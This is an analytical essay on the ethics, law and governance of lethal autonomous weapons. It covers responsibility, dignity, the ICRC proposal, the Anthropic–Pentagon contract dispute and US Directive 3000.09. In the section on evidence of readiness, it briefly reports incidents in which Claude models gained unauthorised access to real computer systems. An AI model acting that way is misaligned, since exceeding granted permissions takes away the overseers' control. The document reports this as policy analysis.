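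Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose instead that one person of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's complaint of unfairness, because the person has volunteered. But accepting responsibility gives that person no more control over the weapon. The promise also means little unless a court would enforce it against a general whose drones had killed a busload of children.

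An army could combine these ideas by requiring a named officer to approve the target class, area, time limit and abort conditions before each mission. That officer would then be accountable for launching the drone on a school day, even if nobody could be held accountable for its last turn. Deveraux (2026), a US Army War College monograph, offers some support for this approach. It urges the Pentagon to define the human judgement it expects throughout an engagement and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

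As weapons become more reliable, there should be fewer wrongful deaths, but a larger share of them will be nobody's fault. If an army launches a drone it knows is bad at recognising tanks, whoever approved the launch is plainly to blame for the results. If the drone has passed thousands of tests and a careful commander sends it somewhere suitable, the rare wrongful attack may be nobody's fault. Careful soldiers also make blameless mistakes, and Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. Blameless deaths are a good reason to investigate and to compensate families, but a weak reason to prefer a weapon that causes more deaths, even if it is easier to find someone to blame for them.

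But punishment also deters. Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, note that accountability has long discouraged harmful acts, and cite an old IBM training manual's warning that a computer "can never be held accountable". A commander who can blame the software has less reason to be careful, so the responsibility gap would cause errors as well as leave no one accountable for them.

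### Dignity and the artillery shell

Heyns's deepest objection is that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). This objection would remain even if a court could always find someone to punish. He argued that taking any life deserves at least some deliberation, and told the council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

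Asaro reaches the same conclusion, writing that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Kahn (2022) quotes this sentence as a very clear statement of the case for prohibition. Asaro argues that states and individuals have a duty, in peace as well as war, not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force by itself. Human Rights Watch adds that these weapons would reduce people to data points, since no machine can understand what a human life is worth.

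An artillery shell can't understand it either, and gunners often fire at map coordinates without ever seeing the people they kill. Yet few people think artillery is an affront to dignity. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion, so it can't justify treating them differently.

Anyone who objects to the drone on grounds of dignity has to explain how artillery is different. If dignity requires someone to think about each person before killing them, most of the killing in modern war violates it. If it requires only that someone think about whether to attack this group of people in this place, the commander who sends the drone into the valley has done so. A more promising answer is that a drone that hunts individuals selects which people to kill. It compares each person with a profile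 and attacks those who match, without any human having considered them, whereas a shell kills whoever is in the place a person chose.

That is a real difference, but armies already sort people by their features, as when a sniper looks for a uniform and a rifle. If Lavender worked as the Israeli officers alleged, it reduced people to scores, and human reviewers who spent 20 seconds on each person did little to restore their dignity. *Crimes of Dispassion* connects autonomous weapons with a longer history of systematic killing that people organised and carried out in colonial wars and genocides. This suggests that the fault lies in treating people as items to process, which can happen whether or not a machine makes the final decision to kill.

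Insisting on human crews for the sake of dignity can also mean more wrongful attacks. Suppose human crews make wrongful attacks 2 percent of the time and a machine 1 percent. Over 10,000 attacks, using the crews would mean 100 more wrongful ones, or 190 more if the machine's rate fell to 0.1 percent. Anyone who thinks dignity outweighs all other considerations has to accept those extra attacks. A person living near the fighting might reasonably prefer the smaller risk of dying to the assurance that whoever killed them had thought about it. The dignity argument doesn't weaken as machines improve, since even a perfect machine would not know what it was doing, but acting on it means accepting more wrongful attacks that a machine would have avoided.

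Error rates do leave out mercy, which defenders of dignity care about. Heyns observes that people might at least have compassion, which robots definitely lack. A soldier may choose not to shoot an enemy the law permits him to kill, because the enemy is very young or is running away, and a trial of target recognition would count that choice as a miss.

### Soldiers can refuse an order

Heyns also worried that governments could use such weapons at home to suppress domestic enemies, terrorise the population and break up demonstrations. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd might then need only a few technicians to obey, instead of many soldiers, any of whom may refuse.

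If an order needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one refuses. If it needs three people, the chance is 14 percent. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch one another, and a single refusal may not stop the order from being carried out. But a leader who isn't sure the troops will obey has a reason for restraint that a leader with obedient machines lacks.

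The obvious reply is that soldiers seldom refuse orders. Most of the exhausted Norwegian cadets in Heller's evidence were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had identified as combatants, and soldiers have carried out massacres throughout history. Heyns points out that robots would not torture or rape unless someone programmed them to, and would not kill out of revenge, panic or spite. Engineers could also program them to reject certain orders and to record what they did, which would give investigators better evidence than soldiers' memories.

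These are good points about soldiers who commit crimes against their government's wishes, but they don't help much when the government itself is committing the crimes. Whoever controls the software can delete the rule against firing on crowds, along with the records, but a government can't change every soldier's conscience overnight, however badly it trains them.

Greater reliability makes this danger worse, because a more reliable weapon is more useful to a tyrant. The argument applies mainly to weapons that identify people and that a small group could control in large numbers. It has little to do with a drone that recognises only tanks, which would be useless against a demonstration. The closest existing case is a fleet of remotely piloted drones, which needs fewer people than an infantry brigade but still needs pilots willing to watch the screen and attack.

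Autonomous weapons may also make it easier to start wars. People hesitate to fight because they fear dying, losing relatives and having to kill, and Heyns argues that autonomous weapons would weaken all three restraints for the side that uses them. Voters might then treat a war as a matter of money and diplomacy. Some writers reply that this argument would count against every accurate weapon, including guided bombs. Heyns sees a difference once one side takes no physical risk, and doubts that such a conflict is still war rather than one-sided killing. His objection fits a powerful state attacking a weak one much better than it fits Ukraine, whose people are in danger however many drones it has.

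### A duty to use the better weapon

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue on moral grounds that if a machine would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it means choosing additional deaths. Heyns and Cummings both think armies might be obliged to use machines that follow the laws of war better than people do. Some human rights groups have already argued that armies with guided bombs should use them instead of less discriminating ones. A robot can also take the risk of moving closer to an unknown person and firing only if the person fires first.

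The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building such a machine with an "ethical governor", which would check each attack against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. The governor's checks are only as reliable as the information it receives. If the robot misidentifies a mop as a rifle, the governor will treat the person holding it as an armed fighter and allow the attack. It could reliably enforce simple limits, such as a boundary or a list of protected buildings, but would be much less reliable on anything that depends on recognising what people are doing.

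Deptula, a retired general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that experienced operators who know the law could use these weapons to advance the aims of the people who want to prohibit them, and that a ban would be counterproductive. His argument depends on designers and commanders imposing suitable controls. It supports particular weapons that have been shown to reduce harm, but not a whole category in advance.

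The duty would arise mostly when communications are jammed or when missiles arrive too quickly for a person to respond. In other cases, the same drone with an operator may well do better.

Whether reliability is enough also depends on which deaths we count. Heyns warns that total casualties could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths per war by 40 percent but made wars twice as frequent, the total would increase by 20 percent. A commander during a war can't do much about how often wars happen and should choose the weapon that harms the fewest civilians. A government deciding whether to build the weapons has to consider how often they would lead to war, so the two could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same drone.

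The choice is hardest for someone who accepts both this duty and the objection from dignity. If crews would kill 20 civilians in a campaign and the machine would kill 19, respect for the dead might be reason enough to keep the crews. If the machine would kill two, it would be hard to explain to 18 families that their relatives died so that a person could make the decision. Treating dignity as one serious consideration among others avoids that result, while still requiring the machine to be clearly better than the crews.

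### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021 the ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits rather than a ban. These would cover the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies use them. Suitable targets would be objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and a human should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

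The ban on unpredictable weapons has support from people who disagree about much else. The political philosopher Leveringhaus found that some of the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency fail to distinguish established weapons from autonomous ones, but still considered autonomous weapons a problem at present because they are unpredictable. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field for much the same reason. The ban would also adjust as technology improved, since it would no longer cover a weapon that became predictable enough. Its weakness is that nobody has agreed how much predictability is enough, or how to measure it for an image recogniser.

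The ban on targeting people is stricter, because no improvement in accuracy would lift it. It fits the evidence that software recognises vehicles much more easily than it recognises what people are doing. It would also cover the ten quadcopters sent to Bakhmut. But it doesn't follow the dignity argument exactly, because it would still allow a drone to destroy a tank and kill the crew without any officer having considered them individually.

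Neither ban would cover the drone in the valley if the army could show that it was predictable, but the drone would probably break the other limits. Its target class, area and duration are narrow, but civilians drive through the valley, and nobody can switch the drone off when the enemy jams the link. To meet the limits, the army would have to close the road or wait for the traffic to stop, and then keep a working link, so it could not use the drone in the conditions where it most wants to. A ship's Phalanx gun would meet the limits much more easily.

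Miller would go further than the ICRC and prohibit every weapon that leaves the human out of the loop, while allowing some human-supervised weapons under strict conditions. Miller argues that only people can follow a moral principle because it is a moral principle. The ban is not meant to close Sparrow's responsibility gap, since Miller thinks people remain responsible for what these weapons do. The problem is that so broad a rule would treat an unsupervised missile interceptor at sea like a drone hunting people in a town.

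If drones ever spared more wounded and surrendering soldiers than infantry do, the ban on targeting people would keep armies from using them, and some soldiers the drones would have spared would die. The best answer to this objection comes from the argument about refusal. A machine that can pick out enemy soldiers in a trench can probably be trained to pick out protesters in a square, and it may later belong to a different government from the one that ordered it.

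## Decide whether to develop weapons that are not yet ready

No army has published evidence that a weapon such as the drone in the valley is reliable enough to use, so governments have to decide whether to develop such weapons without that evidence. A government that waits for proof that they can work will wait forever, because nobody can produce the proof without building and testing some. If it fields them as soon as they look useful, it will discover their faults when they hit the wrong people. A government could instead continue the research but not use the weapons until they are reliable enough.

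The best-known recent defence of this last position is *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published it on 26 February during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei begins by conceding that partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, are vital to the defence of democracy, and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". His notion of a fully autonomous weapon is close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The possibility that a country will need such weapons is enough to justify research, since it can't develop them overnight, but Amodei is not predicting that it will need them.

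Amodei's main claim is that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons. This claim is about general-purpose models such as Claude, so it doesn't count against the Phalanx gun or the Harpy, which work without them. A ruling in the lawsuits that followed, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes an email he sent the Pentagon in January. He wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic is well placed to know about these, but it does not appear to have published an error rate for any targeting task.

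On oversight, Amodei argues that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day, and that they need guardrails that don't exist yet. Heller would object that this compares the machine with an ideal soldier. A bigger problem is that Amodei doesn't describe the guardrails. If he means limits on area, time and target type, armies already know how to set those. If he means a person who can stop each attack, no fully autonomous weapon could qualify, however reliable it became.

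He also writes that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Joint research makes sense because each side has information the other lacks. Anthropic trains the model but, according to the California court, cannot see what military users ask it to do. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model on realistic prompts and compare its answers with people's, but they did not train it. Because Anthropic would profit if its model passed, somebody else should run the final tests.

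Amodei's statement does not treat killing by machine as wrong in itself. Heyns and Miller would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Amodei's stated objections could disappear as the technology improved, so it is important to know what would satisfy him.

### What evidence would be enough

Amodei doesn't name a reliability threshold. Without one, the Pentagon can't know what it would have to show, and Anthropic could keep refusing however good its models became, or drop the restriction whenever that suited it.

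The necessary evidence depends on the job that an army gives the model.

| Job | Evidence that the model is ready |
|---|---|
| Recognising tanks from a drone's camera | Fewer false positives per vehicle than an ordinary image recogniser and than a crew using one, in the conditions set out in the drone's specification |
| Choosing the area, target class and time limit for an attack | Correct answers in cases that experts have already settled, including many in which the right answer is not to attack |
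| Directing a group of drones after the radio link fails | Exercises in which the situation changes after launch, with a count of how often the model exceeds its orders |

A frontier model is probably a poor choice for recognising tanks, since a small program trained for that purpose needs much less computing power. The frontier model could be more useful for planning attacks or directing drones, but those jobs are harder to test. Directing drones takes many decisions in a row. If a mission takes 20 decisions and the model gets each one right 99.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, it will complete about 90 percent of missions without an error. To complete 99 percent without an error, it would have to get each decision right about 99.95 percent of the time.

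The model would also have to stay within its permissions. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The incidents did not involve weapons, but a test of how well a model recognises tanks would not reveal this kind of fault.

Any test result applies only to the version tested. The California court explains that engineers have to train a new model to replace the old one, because they cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic has announced newer models since February, including one called Mythos in April, and Amodei's judgement about the earlier ones may not hold for them. Higher scores in coding or office work wouldn't show whether the newer models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

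Anthropic could answer most of this criticism by adopting Cummings's standard, that a weapon must be significantly better than humans in similar circumstances, and applying it to each job separately. Having an outside body run the tests would make it harder for Anthropic to keep the ban after a model had passed, or to drop it before one did.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon wants suppliers to leave such decisions to the government. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from models that don't quite do what people intend.

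The stronger part of this case concerns who has the authority to decide. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*) adds that commanders face operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a system they depend on.

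Officials saw an example of this in January, after American forces reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked the contractor Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* says the question alarmed the Pentagon, although Anthropic disputes that it signalled disapproval.

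Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, so the disagreement is only about whether a supplier may sell a product with limits on its use. A helicopter manufacturer can tell an army how much the aircraft can lift without claiming a veto over military operations. But the manufacturer gives a figure and shows how it reached it. Anthropic's limit would be easier to defend if the company did the same.

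Parnell also said that the Pentagon doesn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, it is puzzling that officials would not put Anthropic's restriction in the contract. They may have objected to a company setting the rule, or "involvement" may require less than approval of each attack, since a commander who draws a box around a valley is involved. Michael Horowitz, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, points out that American policy and the laws of war already require human responsibility for every weapon, from a bow and arrow to an autonomous one. This limits what counts as lawful but doesn't require anyone to approve each target, so "any lawful use" can include autonomous weapons.

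The other argument is speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has described a night attack on a military base by hundreds of drones, too many for people to fight off. In another scenario, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to respond. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said on a podcast that a human operator may not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, but that an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk "because it's in space". He was arguing that the military needs AI for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system.

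People are too slow in some of these cases. If 200 drones reach the base within two minutes, one operator has 0.6 seconds to approve each shot, and spending ten seconds on each drone would take 17 operators. An operator with ninety seconds has time to approve a shot but not to check much. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and made the wrong decision. But many friendly aircraft were flying there, so even missile defence is safe to automate only where there is little else it could hit.

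One operator could also approve firing on the whole swarm. Like the formation of ten tanks, the swarm would probably count as a specific target group, so the defences would still be semi-autonomous.

These scenarios also concern defence against objects that are plainly attacking, a task the Navy automated in 1980. We can learn little from them about a drone searching for tanks, which can usually wait for a human decision. Michael has not explained why a general-purpose model should guide an interceptor when specialised software already does.

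Anthropic was willing to allow some of these uses, by Michael's own account, and Pirate Wires reports him as saying that it granted an exception for the attack on the base. He complained that he had to imagine every future scenario that might need an exception. He also told the court that the military would have had to call Anthropic in real time for permission. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account of Amodei's answer to a question about a nuclear missile heading for the United States. If those accounts are accurate, the arrangement would have been unworkable, because there is no time to negotiate by telephone while a missile is in the air. A general exception, written in advance, for shooting down missiles and drones in places without civilians would have covered all three cases.

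### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work on 27 February, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Google followed in April. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's amended contract allows "any lawful government purpose", and that Elon Musk's xAI has also granted broad access for classified work.

| Company | Uses allowed | Limit on autonomous weapons | How the limit works |
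|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | A list that included foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | No lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | By contract, and through cloud-only access, OpenAI's safety software and its own cleared staff |
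| Google | Any lawful government purpose | A public commitment against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Critics say that Google cannot veto a use |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language OpenAI published is weaker because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the contract language by itself may prohibit very little.

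OpenAI relies more on supplying its model through the cloud. The company says fully autonomous weapons would need the model to run on computers inside them. That is true for a drone flying beyond radio range. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to drones while the link worked, and the drones could attack without anyone's approval. OpenAI would have to depend on its safety software and staff to notice such use.

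OpenAI also says that later changes to the law or to Pentagon policy won't loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and a standard work on contract law that this appears to be wrong. The published wording seems to support them. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, but the sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date. This could soon matter because the Pentagon has been ordered to rewrite the directive.

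In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, but it sells the Pentagon a model for any lawful purpose. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google and OpenAI both claim the same red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Their published terms are much more permissive than Anthropic's were.

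On paper, OpenAI has more technical control over its model than Anthropic ever had, because it can update the safety software while the military is using the system. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Apparently, the Pentagon was willing to let a supplier's software block requests even though it would not accept a contract that prohibited them.

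### The supply-chain dispute

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

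Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new contract draft and written that they were "very close".

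On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. They held that the President and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

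On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The courts have been deciding how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

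### What is known about adversaries

The argument for continuing research depends heavily on what other countries might field. The evidence that another country is fielding autonomous weapons is strongest for Russia. The strike near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia suggests that Russia is already using them. There is much less evidence that these weapons choose their targets well.

Public evidence about China is thinner. Telecom Live's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* describes American plans to give more autonomy to armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals like China "that could do the same". "Could" refers only to ability, and Michael's missile attack was hypothetical. At the Geneva talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that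 few real weapons would qualify. China may have an advanced secret programme, and it would be reckless to assume that it doesn't. But a government that asks for money because of a Chinese weapon should be able to show legislators what it knows, in private if necessary.

Jamming is the best-documented military reason for more autonomy, but most drones in Ukraine need only last-mile guidance to cope with it, and some trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Jamming therefore justifies last-mile guidance now, but it justifies weapons that find their own targets only where no pilot can see the target beforehand.

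An army that needs a pilot for each drone could lose to a swarm simply because it has too few trained people, even if its pilots chose targets more accurately. To match an enemy that sends 1,000 drones with one pilot for every ten, it would need 1,000 pilots to the enemy's 100. This shortage of pilots is a more persuasive argument for autonomy than the 90-second missile, because it applies to attack as well as defence. But the drones still wouldn't have to select targets by themselves, since one officer could assign ten drones to ten vehicles on a screen and let them fly there unaided.

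### Research, stockpiles and use

Developing a weapon, building it in large numbers and using it are separate decisions, and the adversary argument supports them to different degrees.

Because autonomous weapons take years to develop, the case for researching them early is stronger than the case for stockpiling them early. Suppose a reliable weapon takes eight years to develop and test and another year to build in quantity, and an army expects three years' warning before a rival's weapon becomes a serious threat. If the army starts only when the warning comes, it will be six years late. If it has already done six years of research, it can finish development in two years and build the weapons in one, so it will be ready in time without having stockpiled any before the warning.

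With only one year's warning, the army could barely build the weapons in time, and only if it had already finished all the testing. If it expected no warning, it would need the weapons in storage. A stockpile is justified only if the rival can attack with less warning than the army's factories need to build the weapons. Small drones are quick to build, so the army could store tested software and parts for ordinary drones instead of finished autonomous weapons.

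Using the weapon requires a different kind of evidence. A rival's drone can change how much a commander stands to gain from an attack, but it does not make the commander's own drone any better at telling a tank from a tractor. If the enemy's advance doubles the value of destroying a tank, a threshold of 90 percent certainty falls to about 82 percent under the formula given earlier, *C*/(*C* + *V*). The drone would fail both thresholds in the valley with few tanks, where the example classifier's precision was 49 percent. Destroying a tank would have to become more than nine times as valuable for the drone to meet the formula's threshold, and even then it would fail a minimum standard of "more likely than not."

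The enemy can also lower the human baseline to that of artillery by jamming every link. This is a legitimate reason to use a weapon that would otherwise not be good enough, but revenge and imitation are not. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an enemy's violations do not release an army from its duties to civilians. If Russia sends inaccurate autonomous drones into Ukrainian cities, Ukraine has a strong reason to develop better defences, but it is still not allowed to be equally inaccurate.

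### The pressure to use what exists

Many critics doubt that a government can keep the decision to develop a weapon separate from the decision to field it. They argue that once it has paid for the weapon, trained crews and promised results, it will be tempted to lower the standard instead of cancelling the programme. The Pentagon's history with cluster munitions supports their view, since the Pentagon dropped its limit on unexploded bomblets just before the limit took effect.

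Hegseth's January memorandum gives more reason for concern. It requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also directs the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That rule is not specific to weapons, but if a weapon depended on such a model, repeating the 2,995 test flights would take the whole 30 days.

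Plans for a new American command could increase this pressure. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to help the armed forces adopt autonomous and robotic equipment faster. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will combine procurement with operations so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt weapons quickly. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up its own component command.

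The Pentagon plans to set up its Autonomous Warfare Command on a short timetable. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo from the team setting up the command. The team was due to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December. It is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, send the President a nominee for commander by 7 January, and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but the team noted that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if no legislation arrives.

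The command's approved mission refers to "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that pilots steer and robots that carry supplies, so "autonomous" in its title doesn't mean that its weapons will choose their own targets. Learning quickly from the front is a sensible lesson to take from Ukraine. But the mission, as Vincent quotes it, mentions speed, scale and cost, but not reliability. If the same organisation buys the drones, operates them and decides whether they passed their tests, officers who report a fault will be delaying their own commander's programme. Testers who answer to somebody else would reduce that problem, as long as the Barrier Removal Board could not overrule them.

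The pressure to use weapons is a weaker argument against research itself, because researchers also discover when weapons don't work. The Air Force learned that its targeting program was overconfident because testers tried it in new conditions. An army that stopped such research could still buy drones, but it would have fewer people able to check the manufacturers' confident claims. Research is most dangerous when the people who want to field the weapon control the results, so someone else should control them.

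### How rivals might respond

Research in one country can also frighten another into doing the same. Both may then spend heavily on weapons that neither trusts and gain no advantage over each other. This could happen even if both would prefer that nobody had them.

In a simple model, whether two rival countries develop the weapons depends on how much each would gain from being the only one to have them and how sure it is that the other will refrain. Suppose each country scores 3 if both refrain, 2 if both develop the weapons, and 1 if only its rival does. If being the only one with the weapons is worth 4, each country does better by developing them whatever the other does, although both would score higher if neither did. If being the only one with them is worth just 2.5, because the weapons are unreliable or allies would object, a country does better by refraining as long as it is more than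 two-thirds sure that its rival will refrain too.

Supporters of research often assume the first case and supporters of a treaty the second. Existing weapons perform poorly, which suggests that being the only country to have them is still a modest advantage, and this favours restraint. But it's hard for a country to be two-thirds sure of a rival's intentions. Inspectors could count missiles in a silo, but a drone that needs an operator's approval may be able to attack by itself after someone changes a setting. Russia's refusal to negotiate in Geneva makes trust harder still, and mutual restraint isn't an option for a country that, like Ukraine, already faces Russian autonomous drones.

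Neither country can easily tell the other's research from preparation for war, either. A laboratory that trains software to recognise tanks looks much the same whether its government plans to use the software next year or never. Governments could make the difference clearer by publishing their rules for using the weapons, inviting observers to tests, and not building large stockpiles.

Some research is much less threatening than a drone that hunts tanks. Guns and interceptors that stop drone swarms protect people whether or not the drones are autonomous, although a rival may worry if these systems make its own weapons useless. Better test methods help every country find faults before they harm civilians. Radio links that resist jamming would be particularly valuable, because the main military reason for removing the operator is that the link fails.

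## Approve, limit and withdraw a weapon

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets out who decides whether soldiers may use an autonomous weapon and what they must check first. If the loitering drone in the valley were American, three senior officials would have to approve it twice, because it finds and attacks tanks without an operator selecting them.

### Two approvals

The Department of Defense requires one approval before "formal development" and another before "fielding", which means making a weapon available for operational use.

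| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Limits | The design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else the weapon stops or asks an operator | Crews, training and displays have been shown to allow proper judgment and care |
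| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against an enemy who responds | The tests have assessed reliability in those conditions |
| Faults | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of failure | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and somebody is monitoring it for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first approval is required only before formal development, which begins later than the name suggests. In a major programme, it begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. In smaller programmes, it begins after a preliminary design review. An American laboratory can therefore train software to recognise tanks, and build early prototypes, without the three officials' approval. This fits the view that research should continue while today's weapons stay out of use.

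Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but using a prototype in operations does. Sending ten experimental quadcopters to kill whatever they found near a front line, as happened at Bakhmut, would probably count as fielding.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, although they still go through ordinary procurement, testing and legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised defences are exempt if they shoot at objects, not people, to protect crewed ships, occupied bases or deployed drones. For ships and bases, the exemption covers only defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to counter manually. It includes the Phalanx gun but would not include a sentry gun that selected people to shoot. Autonomous weapons such as jammers are also exempt if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

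These exemptions fit the evidence reasonably well. They cover tasks in which people are often too slow and the targets are machines, and they require an operator who can step in. But they don't require the airspace to be clear of friendly aircraft. In 2003, supervised Patriot batteries fired at friendly aircraft that their computers had misidentified as missiles.

A drone that can either wait for an operator's approval or attack on its own needs the senior review, even if its maker advertises only the first mode. The review also applies if the army adds an autonomous mode to an older weapon. Regional commanders need senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If somebody checks the settings, these rules close much of the gap left by weapons whose autonomy depends on a setting.

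The directive has a larger gap for software that only recommends targets. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so a headquarters can probably use a program such as Maven to propose a thousand targets even if the three officials have not approved the program.

### Tests after each change

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon has to go through realistic tests, whether or not it needs the senior review. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour, try to hack the weapon, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its software with new data.

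When the software changes after the first operational tests, the testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. They should use simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible. If a change gives the drone a new operating state, such as a mode for searching in fog, the director of operational test and evaluation can order extra tests of that state. A change in how the drone switches between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

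The three officials have to review the drone again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. Adding lorries to the drone's target profile would surely qualify, and so would moving it from an empty valley to a town. It is much less clear whether a weekly update that teaches it to recognise a new camouflage pattern would. A hundred small updates could produce a very different weapon even if none of them was substantial. The officials could prevent this by comparing each version with the one they approved, instead of with last week's.

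When the military need is urgent, any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver clause covers the two approvals and the checks listed for them. It does not mention the directive's separate sections on testing and legal review, so under the directive an urgently needed drone still has to pass realistic tests. That protection may be weak, however, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute.

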